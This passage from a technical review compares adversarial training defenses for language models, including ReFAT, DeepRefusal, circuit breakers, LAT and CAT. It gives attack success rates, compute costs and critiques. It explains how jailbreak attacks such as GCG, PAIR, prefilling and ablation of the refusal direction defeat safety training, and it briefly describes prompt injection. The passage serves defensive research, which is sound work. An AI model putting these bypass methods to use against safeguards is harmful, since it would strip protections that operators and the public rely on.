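Other tokens may also help the model refuse. Yu and colleagues define H as the activations at the last token of the user's turn. If the trainer subtracts d only there, the words of the request keep their full signal, and the model can use it through attention while writing its answer. Chowdhury and colleagues found that these words can be informative even in roleplay jailbreaks.

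The training set-up also allows a shortcut. The trainer subtracts d only from harmful requests, so any trace the subtraction leaves perfectly predicts that the model should refuse. If repeated subtraction pushes activations outside their normal range, the model could learn to refuse whenever this happens, without finding any new evidence of harm. Shifting some harmless requests too, and training the model to answer them, could close off the shortcut, but Yu and colleagues do not report this control. The shortcut is unlikely to explain all of their results, because ReFAT also helps against attacks that change only the prompt.

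A model may also pass this kind of training without acquiring independent grounds for refusal. Coalson and Hong point out that removing one direction at a time lets a model fall back on directions it learned earlier. They trained Llama 3 8B for ten rounds, finding a new refusal direction in each round and removing only that direction while training the model to refuse. When they then removed all ten directions together, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 97 percent. With their own method, which removes all the earlier directions in every round, the rate in the same test was 1 percent. The ten-round variant differs from ReFAT, which re-estimates its direction every four steps and uses averages instead of a gradient search, but it shows that a model can learn several refusal directions under single-direction ablation and still lose almost all its ability to refuse when they are removed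 together.

### Training data and evaluation

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from a dataset that Zou and colleagues had assembled in 2024 for another defence. The harmless requests come from UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations. To discourage over-refusal, Yu and colleagues added 150 safe prompts from XSTest, with answers written by Llama 3 8B.

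All three models were trained on these ready-made answers, so Mistral and Gemma learned from answers in Llama's style on the XSTest prompts, which may have weakened their results. Coalson and Hong tested their own method on Gemma 2 2B, comparing fixed answers like these with answers generated by the model being trained. Using the model's own answers led to a 46.8 percent lower attack success rate and 5.6 percent more compliance with harmless requests.

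For the evaluation, Yu and colleagues used 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and the handwritten HumanJailbreaks templates, and they also ablated the refusal feature directly. Each attack success rate is an average over three judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 2 and a version of StrongReject. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's errors, though it can't remove errors that all three share.

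They compared ReFAT with four other kinds of training:

- Refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT and never removes d.
- R2D2, a method from the HarmBench paper, trains on a constantly updated pool of GCG attacks.
- CAT uses gradients to find harmful changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens.
- LAT uses gradients to find harmful changes to the residual stream.

Yu and colleagues tested LAT using a Llama 3 8B model that LAT's developers had released, so its training data differ from those of the other models. R2D2 has no result for Gemma because training was unstable and ran into memory problems.

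### Results on the three models

The figures are attack success rates in percent, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
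| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
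| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 7B | CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

The comparison with refusal training is the most informative because it isolates the effect of removing d. In Llama 3, adding refusal examples alone had almost no effect on the success rates of GCG, PAIR and ablation. Training on the same examples with d removed in half of the steps lowered GCG's success rate from 28.3 to 13.3 percent, PAIR's from 29.1 to 11.5 and ablation's from 50.8 to 10.4. Mistral and Gemma show similar gaps. The largest is for ablation on Mistral, where the success rate fell from 70.0 to 21.1 percent.

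The handwritten templates are an exception. Refusal training alone cut their success rate on Mistral from 72.9 percent to 15.3 percent, and ReFAT lowered it by only about 9 points more. On Gemma, the rate was 9.90 percent after either method. Most of the progress against these templates therefore came from the additional refusal data. Llama 3 had little room to improve against the templates or AutoDAN, since both attacks succeeded less often than direct requests.

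ReFAT's advantage is clearest against refusal ablation, which is also the attack simulated in its training. The test attack uses the affine form instead of subtracting d, so the models' robustness is not limited to the exact formula used in training. However, Yu and colleagues do not specify whether they recomputed the direction for each trained model before attacking it. If they reused the original model's direction, training could have moved the signal elsewhere, and an attacker who recomputed the direction might do much better.

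Models trained with ReFAT still depend on the refusal feature to some degree. Ablating it raises the attack success rate from 5.79 to 21.1 percent for Mistral and from 5.17 to 18.8 percent for Gemma, but only from 7.60 to 10.4 percent for Llama 3.

The prompt attacks are a better test of whether the training generalises, because ReFAT did not train on them. R2D2 did train on GCG attacks, yet GCG succeeded on 22.5 percent of requests to the R2D2 version of Llama 3, compared with 13.3 percent for the ReFAT version. The rates for LAT and CAT were lower still, at 9.06 and 11.8 percent. Against PAIR, ReFAT had the lowest rate on all three models. Across the three models and five attacks, ReFAT was the best method in 11 of 15 combinations, and it used much less computation than the other adversarial methods.

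Some of these leads are too small to be reliable. With 400 requests and a success rate near 12 percent, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, not counting errors by the judges. Yu and colleagues also report only one figure per combination, with no range across repeated training runs. ReFAT's leads of about 3 points over CAT against GCG on Mistral and Gemma could disappear in another run, but its lead of almost 35 points over LAT under ablation is very unlikely to be due to chance.

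LAT's weakness under ablation is surprising, since LAT also attacks the residual stream during training and searches for the most harmful change. The released model still fulfilled 45.0 percent of the requests with its refusal feature ablated, not much better than refusal training. Training against a size-limited gradient search evidently did not prepare this model for the removal of the whole feature. The model also came from elsewhere and had different training data, which may have contributed to the result.

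### Side effects on harmless requests

The models kept nearly all of their general ability. MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers, MT-Bench scores run up to 10, and the XSTest column shows the percentage of safe prompts the model answered. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 65.9 | 7.24 | 97.2 |
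| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 65.0 | 6.85 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 65.2 | 6.98 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 58.9 | 7.02 | 92.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 58.2 | 6.70 | 88.4 |
| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 58.2 | 6.94 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 52.0 | 6.60 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 52.4 | 6.46 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 52.4 | 6.53 | 88.7 |

ReFAT matched or slightly beat refusal training on all nine measurements, so removing d caused no visible loss in performance beyond that of refusal training. ReFAT's largest change from an original model was on Mistral, where the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by 4 points. Mistral did worse with the other adversarial methods, answering 83.6 percent of the prompts after CAT and 80.0 percent after R2D2. The LAT version of Llama 3 answered 98.0 percent, but it scored only 63.8 on MMLU and 6.54 on MT-Bench.

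XSTest compliance rates are probably inflated for every method that trained on the 150 XSTest prompts, because the 100 test prompts come from the same benchmark. The same three judges also scored compliance, although a classifier like Llama Guard 2 is designed to detect unsafe text, not to recognise refusals. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, which avoids testing on a benchmark used for training. With ReFAT, Llama 3 refused none of them, Mistral refused 2 and Gemma refused 6. With CAT, Mistral refused 11 and Gemma refused 15. However, this is an easy test because few exam questions sound dangerous.

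### Refusals that open in a friendly tone

Yu and colleagues compared how the original Llama 3 and the ReFAT version answered harmful requests with and without the refusal feature ablated. Without ablation, both gave the same standard refusal. With the feature ablated, the original model opened with a cheerful remark about the request and then fulfilled it. The ReFAT model also opened cheerfully, but then refused or explained why the request was harmful. Asked about identity theft, it began with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" and then declined to give instructions.

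Ablation therefore still changes the opening and tone of the ReFAT model's answers, as it does in the original, but the model no longer goes on to comply. Yu and colleagues describe the original model as falling into a "helpful mode" after its friendly start. The ReFAT model can evidently leave that mode within a sentence or so, possibly because it re-evaluates the request while writing, using the tokens of the request or its own first words. Its decision would then no longer depend entirely on the activations just before the answer. The published answers are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often this happens or which tokens the model relies on.

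### Failures in other languages and colloquial English

Some GCG attacks still broke the ReFAT version of Llama 3, often by changing the language or style of its answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the Alpaca instructions used to compute the refusal direction. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in standard English may separate them poorly in other kinds of language. If so, training with that direction removed prepares the model poorly for attacks that use such language.

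This explanation doesn't quite match their description of the training. They used the Alpaca instructions in their analysis of jailbreaks, but during training they drew the harmless prompts from the training data, which consist of UltraChat conversations and XSTest prompts. UltraChat might have the same shortcoming if its prompts are mostly standard English. But then the model would also have had little practice refusing or answering in other styles, so the failures could come from the training examples and have little to do with the refusal direction.

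Yu and colleagues recommend computing d from more varied prompts, which would be enough if the direction is the problem. If the training examples are the problem, the training set also needs refusals in many languages and styles. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing only the prompts used to compute d and keeping the training examples fixed. The size of the problem is also unknown, because Yu and colleagues present only a couple of failed cases and do not count how many of the remaining GCG successes involve a change of language or style.

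### Tuning and later attempts to repeat the results

Attacks such as GCG take a lot of compute, so Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT on only 40 AdvBench requests. They tried four probabilities of removing d and four ranges of layers. With 40 requests, each answer changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and at a rate of 15 percent the standard error is almost 6 points. The chosen settings may therefore be well short of the best ones, or may have looked good partly by luck. Yu and colleagues also drew 200 test requests from AdvBench, and they do not say whether these exclude the 40 used for tuning.

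Yu and colleagues ran CAT and R2D2 with the default settings from each method's official code. They report that these settings were already highly optimised and that small changes often made the results much worse. However, only ReFAT's settings were chosen for this mixture of data, which could explain some of the narrow differences between the methods. It is less likely to explain the results under ablation, where CAT trails ReFAT by 26 to 46 points.

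The more serious doubt is whether the results carry over to other implementations and models. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained eight models with ReFAT at its default settings, and five of them scored below their undefended versions on a measure that combines safety with answer quality.

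## The cost of ReFAT compared with searching for attacks

The other adversarial methods in ReFAT's evaluation search for an attack during training, while ReFAT calculates one from two averages. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT needs 1,700 times fewer forward and backward passes through the network than R2D2, and 10 times fewer than CAT and LAT. ReFAT does need the fewest passes of the four, but the R2D2 figure is too high, and neither figure converts directly into hours or money.

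### What each method computes

R2D2 attacks the text of the request. Mazeika and colleagues keep a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improve them as the model changes, because producing one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which was too long to start afresh for every example. At each training step they draw eight prompts from the pool and run five rounds of token search on each. A round takes one backward pass to propose replacement tokens and several hundred forward passes to test them. They then update the weights using three losses, which make the harmful answer less likely, make a refusal more likely and preserve ordinary helpfulness. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

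CAT, described in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024), attacks the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. It adds a small vector to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, then adjusts these added vectors over ten gradient steps, within a size limit, to make the harmful answer more likely. The model then learns to refuse with the added vectors in place. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text.

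LAT runs the same kind of search in the residual stream. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the activations of only the prompt tokens at four layers of Llama 2 7B, with a separate size limit for each layer. They combined this with an attack on the embeddings, and did the same for Llama 3 8B. ReFAT's evaluation used a LAT model that they released, so some of that model's robustness may come from the embedding attack.

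### Counting the passes

Yu and colleagues report the number of forward and backward passes per training step. The last two columns are calculated from these counts, with ReFAT set to 1.

| Method | Forward | Backward | All passes | Backward pass counted as two forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 1,029 | 737 |
| CAT and LAT | 11 | 11 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
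| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The counts for R2D2 and CAT come from a derivation by Xhonneux and colleagues. Each of R2D2's five search rounds takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, and the ordinary training update adds one of each, for a total of 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes. Each of CAT's ten search steps takes one forward and one backward pass, and the update again adds one of each, for a total of 11 forward and 11 backward passes.

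Yu and colleagues do not derive ReFAT's extra half pass, but their settings suggest where it comes from. Every four steps, the trainer runs 64 prompts to recompute the difference in means, an average of 16 prompts per step. With a batch of 32, as for Llama 3 and Mistral, this adds half a forward pass per training example. Gemma had a batch of 8, so it adds two. If this explanation is right, ReFAT's count for Gemma is 3/1, not the 1.5/1 in the paper, and CAT needs only 5.5 times as many passes as ReFAT there. Recomputing the difference in means every 16 steps would bring a batch of 8 back to half a pass. The extra passes also need less compute and memory than ordinary ones, because the prompts have no answers attached and the trainer stores nothing for a gradient.

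The figure of 1,700 matches the forward passes alone:

2,566 / 1.5 ≈ 1,711

Yu and colleagues describe it as the ratio of all forward and backward passes, which is much lower:

(2,566 + 6) / (1.5 + 1) ≈ 1,029

The same sum for CAT and LAT gives 22/2.5, or about 9, so "10x" is a fair rounding.

A backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. Counting it as two forward passes lowers the ratio for R2D2 to 2,578/3.5, or about 737, and raises the ratio for CAT and LAT to 33/3.5, or about 9.4. But with LoRA, most weights need no gradient, so the arithmetic in a backward pass is closer to that of one forward pass, and the true ratios lie between the two columns. Across both ways of counting, ReFAT takes 17 to 25 percent more compute than refusal training for Llama 3 and Mistral.

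These ratios also apply only if every training example is harmful. The search methods attack only harmful requests, and a harmless one needs just one forward and one backward pass. In the CAT recipe of Xhonneux and colleagues, one example in eight is harmful, so CAT averages 4.5 passes per example, only 1.8 times ReFAT's 2.5. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, as in ReFAT's training data, CAT averages 12 passes and R2D2 1,287, or about 5 and 515 times as many as ReFAT. CAT therefore probably needs two to five times as many passes as ReFAT, rather than ten times as many.

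### Hours, memory and money

Some passes take much longer than others. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. One likely reason is that a graphics processor can test many candidate prompts at once, whereas each step of a gradient search can start only after the previous one finishes.

Estimates of the compute R2D2 needs also depend on the training settings. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed 2,000 training steps with 32 attacked prompts each, based partly on the public code. They timed one update at 1,567.8 seconds on a single A100, compared with 3.2 seconds for CAT, so 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours. But Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight attacked prompts each, which needs about a sixteenth as many search passes. They report 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

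*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller gaps for text classifiers trained with these methods. R2D2 took 22 times as much arithmetic per step as LAT on Llama 3.1 8B and 5 times as much on Qwen 2.5 3B. The pass counts in ReFAT's evaluation imply a ratio of about 117. Classifiers produce a label instead of an answer, so these ratios may not carry over to chat models, but they show how much the gap depends on the implementation.

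Yu and colleagues give no training times or memory use for ReFAT. The best cost figures for competing methods come from *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025). *MixAT* estimates that R2D2 training cost 192 dollars for Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral. For Llama 3 8B, CAT cost about 32 dollars and LAT about 7, although both use the same number of passes per step. CAT ran for 760 steps on three A100s, and LAT for 100 steps on one H200, which is newer and faster.

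Cutting the cost of that LAT run ninefold would save only about six dollars, so gradient search is affordable for models of this size. The saving matters more for developers who retrain often or train large models, since costs grew roughly in line with model size. CAT cost 113 dollars for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Memory is also a constraint, since LAT needed 78 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B and CAT needed 57. ReFAT keeps only one extra vector per layer, so it should need about as much memory as refusal training.

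ReFAT also saves the work of collecting harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues generated theirs with Zephyr 7B, which takes little compute, but some organisations may prefer not to produce or store such text.

ReFAT doesn't reduce the compute needed to test a defence, which is the same however the model was trained and can exceed the compute used for training. At 20 minutes per attack, running GCG on the 400 requests in ReFAT's evaluation would take about 133 processor-hours for each model, slightly more than the R2D2 training run. Because testing takes so much compute, Xhonneux and colleagues and Dékány and colleagues ran their main tests on only 40 requests.

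### What the extra computation buys

In ReFAT's own evaluation, methods that need more compute beat it in only four cases. The only sizeable lead was LAT's against GCG attacks on Llama 3, which was about four points, or two standard errors. The other three leads were about one point or less.

Training on attacks found by token search does help a model resist such attacks. In the original experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 5.9 percent of requests to the R2D2 model and 31.8 percent of those to Llama 2 7B. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR.

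Dékány and colleagues show more clearly what token search adds. Their method, MixAT, paraphrases half of the harmful requests in ways meant to persuade the model, then applies CAT's gradient search to the embeddings. One version also used token-search attacks for a tenth of the training examples. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" is the percentage of requests for which at least one of their attacks succeeded, and the last column is the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered.

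| Training | Estimated cost in dollars | GCG | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 32.3 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, retrained | 7.1 | 17.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 8.3 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with token search | 64.2 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

Adding token search cut GCG's successes from nine of 40 requests to one, but training took nearly eight times as long. Most of the improvement against the combined attacks came from paraphrases, which cost less than a dollar per run to generate. CAT cost more than plain MixAT here, and at least one attack succeeded against it on 82.5 percent of requests. How well a method covered different kinds of attack therefore mattered more than how much searching it did.

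The robust models in this table refuse many harmless requests. CAT answered 48.4 percent of the safe prompts, while the CAT version of the same model answered 96.6 percent in ReFAT's evaluation. The difference probably comes largely from the 150 XSTest prompts that Yu and colleagues added to the training data, so a small amount of suitable data may reduce over-refusal more than changing how much compute the attack takes. Dékány and colleagues did not test ReFAT, and Yu and colleagues did not report for how many requests at least one attack succeeded.

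### Cheaper searches

Much of the difference in compute between ReFAT and CAT comes from CAT's ten search steps. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single step, using CAPO, a variant of CAT that trains on preferences between two answers. On Gemma 2B, one-step training lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, though it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. By the counting method above, a one-step search takes two forward and two backward passes, only 1.6 times ReFAT's total. This was a preliminary test on one small model with one attack, but it makes one-step search an obvious baseline, which ReFAT's evaluation did not include.

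Generating all the attacks once, before training, could also reduce computation, but it weakened the defense when Dékány and colleagues tried it with MixAT. On Llama 3 8B, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25 to 52.5 percent. Attacks on the original model evidently become much less useful for training as its weights change. A refusal direction may go out of date more slowly, since Xie and colleagues succeeded with a fixed one.

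He et al. reduced the computation needed for the search by running it on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed. They also trained a small correction to the activations instead of all the weights. Compared with LAT, the two changes together reduced arithmetic by 29.6 percent on average, time per step by 12.7 to 31.8 percent and peak memory by 56.6 to 73.8 percent. But they protected the model less well. GCG's success rate on the Llama 3.1 8B classifier was 15 percent, compared with 2 percent after full LAT. On a smaller model, removing half the neurons instead of a quarter made the search nearly useless, raising GCG's success rate from 33 to 89 percent.

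*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) aims to get more from the same search by giving more weight to the examples on which the attack does the most damage. This adds little computation, but training still requires the search, which ReFAT avoids.

For some threats, the strongest attacks still take a lot of resources to simulate. One example is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads while doing a task contains instructions from an attacker. One way to generate such attacks is to train a second language model by reinforcement learning, retraining it as the defender improves. *SecPO* (2026) calls this almost infeasible outside the leading companies. ReFAT could avoid this training only if prompt injection also works by suppressing a direction that a trainer can estimate from two averages.

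## DeepRefusal: ablating one fixed direction at random layers and tokens

Yu and colleagues did not test ReFAT against prefilling, an attack that starts the model's answer with compliant words and lets the model continue. Prefilling needs no search and no change to the weights. Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, trains against prefilling and refusal ablation together. It removes a single direction, chosen before training starts, at random layers and tokens.

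### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that prefilling works because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. Models learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect just by making the opening phrase likely.

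To check whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the chat and base versions at each position in a set of ready-made harmful answers. The two versions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. This matters because the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

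Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the model gives this answer about once in 1,100 attempts. If an attacker supplies the first token, only the second factor matters, and the model completes the answer nine times out of ten.

Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which rarely begin that way once the model has learned its refusal phrase.

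Qi and colleagues therefore put the beginnings of harmful answers into the training data. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model had to refuse straight away, and the other half, it received the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to continue with the refusal. The table shows the success rate of prefilling attacks, in percent, by the number of tokens supplied.

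| Llama 2 7B | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat version | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After the additional training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The training also lowered GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 65.6 to 19.0 percent. GCG usually searches for a string that makes a compliant opening likely, so it relies on the same weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few output tokens.

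The opening words of a refusal may be linked to the refusal direction too. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training on refusals with varied openings can make refusal ablation less effective. The direction may partly encode the stock phrase that is about to follow. In that case, prefilling and ablation would exploit overlapping weaknesses, and training against one should help against the other. DeepRefusal's component tests provide evidence on this.

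### The direction, the random draws and the loss

Xie and colleagues choose the direction as Arditi and colleagues did, keeping the candidate that performs best in the addition and removal tests on validation prompts. They scale this vector to length 1 to get r, and use the same r for every layer throughout training.

Random draws then determine where to remove r. Each layer l gets a draw Q_l, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each token position t in that layer gets its own draw M_(l,t) with the same probability:

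h' = h − Q_l · M_(l,t) · r(r·h)

The projection applies only where both draws are 1, so it affects a fraction p² of the layer-token pairs. Xie and colleagues settled on p = 0.5, which makes this fraction a quarter.

DeepRefusal makes separate random draws for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Removing r from either of the first two deletes only what the current layer adds along r. Removing it from the residual stream deletes everything earlier layers have written along r, although later layers can write along r again. At p = 0.5, a token's residual stream has about a 10 percent chance (0.75⁸) of passing through eight layers without a removal. The model therefore cannot rely on a signal along r lasting through the network, but at any point the signal is likely to be intact at some other tokens.

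The loss combines these removals with the prefixes of Qi and colleagues:

L = −α · E[log p(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer)] − (1 − α) · E[log p(answer | harmless request)]

The removals apply in both terms. The weight α is 0.2, as in the earlier work, and k is between 20 and 25. Xie and colleagues cite a finding that the first refusing token usually appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal, so these prefixes extend just past the point where the model would normally have refused. The training data also include harmful requests with an immediate refusal, but the printed loss has no term for them, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to decide how to weight them.

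The data consist of 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless UltraChat conversations and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark. Training makes one pass through the data with rank-16 LoRA and takes about 45 minutes on one A100.

### How the method differs from ReFAT

| | ReFAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One per layer, recomputed every four steps | One for the whole network, fixed before training |
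| Check that it controls refusal | None | Addition and removal tests |
| Operation | Subtraction of d | Projection |
| Where | All layers above roughly the first quarter | Random layers and token positions |
| Examples affected | Harmful | Harmful and harmless |
| Harmful answers needed | No | Yes, for the prefixes |

Two of these differences avoid problems with ReFAT. Projection cannot overshoot, as repeated subtraction can. Also removing r from harmless requests stops the model from treating traces of the removal as a sign of harm.

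If training moves the refusal signal from r to another direction, DeepRefusal still ablates only r during training, but an attacker can find and ablate the new direction. Xie and colleagues therefore tested ablation once with the original model's direction and once with a direction recomputed from the trained model.

### Circuit breakers and the other baselines

The comparison includes LAT, CAT, and refusal training on the same data as DeepRefusal, with and without the harmful prefixes. It also includes circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. DeepRefusal takes its harmful training requests from the dataset they built.

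Circuit breakers act on the activations that accompany harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. The trainer runs harmful text through the original model and the model in training, and compares their activations in two layers. The first loss is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, cut off at zero, so it pushes the new activations towards a right angle with the original ones but not past it. On harmless text, a second loss keeps the new activations close to the original ones. The first loss has more weight early in training, and the weight then shifts towards the second.

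This does not teach the model any particular reply, so a model that starts on a harmful answer may break off into gibberish. In their own evaluation of Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues lowered the success rate of prefilling from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) warns that the original tests may have overestimated the method's robustness, partly because outside evaluators were finding working handwritten jailbreaks.

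### Results on four models

Xie and colleagues tested the models on 500 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, except for GCG, where they used 100. They do not name the judge. The figures are attack success rates in percent. "Old r" means ablation with the original model's direction, and "new r" means ablation with a direction recomputed from the trained model. For Mistral, which is weakly safety-trained, the direction for "old r" comes from the version with refusal training, and they report no results for "new r".

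| Model | Training | No attack | Handwritten | CodeAttack | GCG | Old r | New r | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 2.4 | 7.0 | 87.1 | 24.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 0.2 | 3.0 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training with prefixes | 0.6 | 4.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
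| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.0 | 0.5 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.2 | 7.6 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal training | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 | 73.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal training with prefixes | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Circuit breakers | 0.2 | 2.0 | 42.1 | 24.0 | 7.9 | 66.0 | 5.4 |
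| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 4.2 | 10.6 | 89.6 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 0.0 | 3.5 | 73.9 | 40.0 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training with prefixes | 0.0 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 2.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Circuit breakers | 0.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
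| Gemma 7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 36.7 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 94.8 | – | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 0.0 | 17.7 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 35.3 | – | 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training with prefixes | 0.0 | 10.1 | 92.5 | 40.0 | 4.0 | – | 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 0.4 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 1.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

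Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduces attack success by about 95 percent overall, but adding up the attack columns gives 91 percent. The reduction is over 99 percent for Llama 3 and Gemma, 86 percent for Llama 2 and 81 percent for Mistral. Most of the shortfall comes from CodeAttack, which still succeeds on 73.5 percent of requests to Mistral, and from ablation with a recomputed direction, which succeeds on 36.9 percent of requests to Llama 2.

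The Llama 2 result is consistent with training having moved the refusal signal. Ablating the old direction never succeeds, but ablating a new one succeeds on more than a third of requests. The signal seems to move easily in Llama 2. Ordinary refusal training, which ablates nothing, cut the old direction's success rate from 90.4 to 20.7 percent, while a new direction still reached 73.3 percent. In Llama 3 and Gemma, the old direction remained nearly as effective as a new one after refusal training. A defence based on a fixed direction may therefore work best in models whose refusal signal stays in place during fine-tuning.

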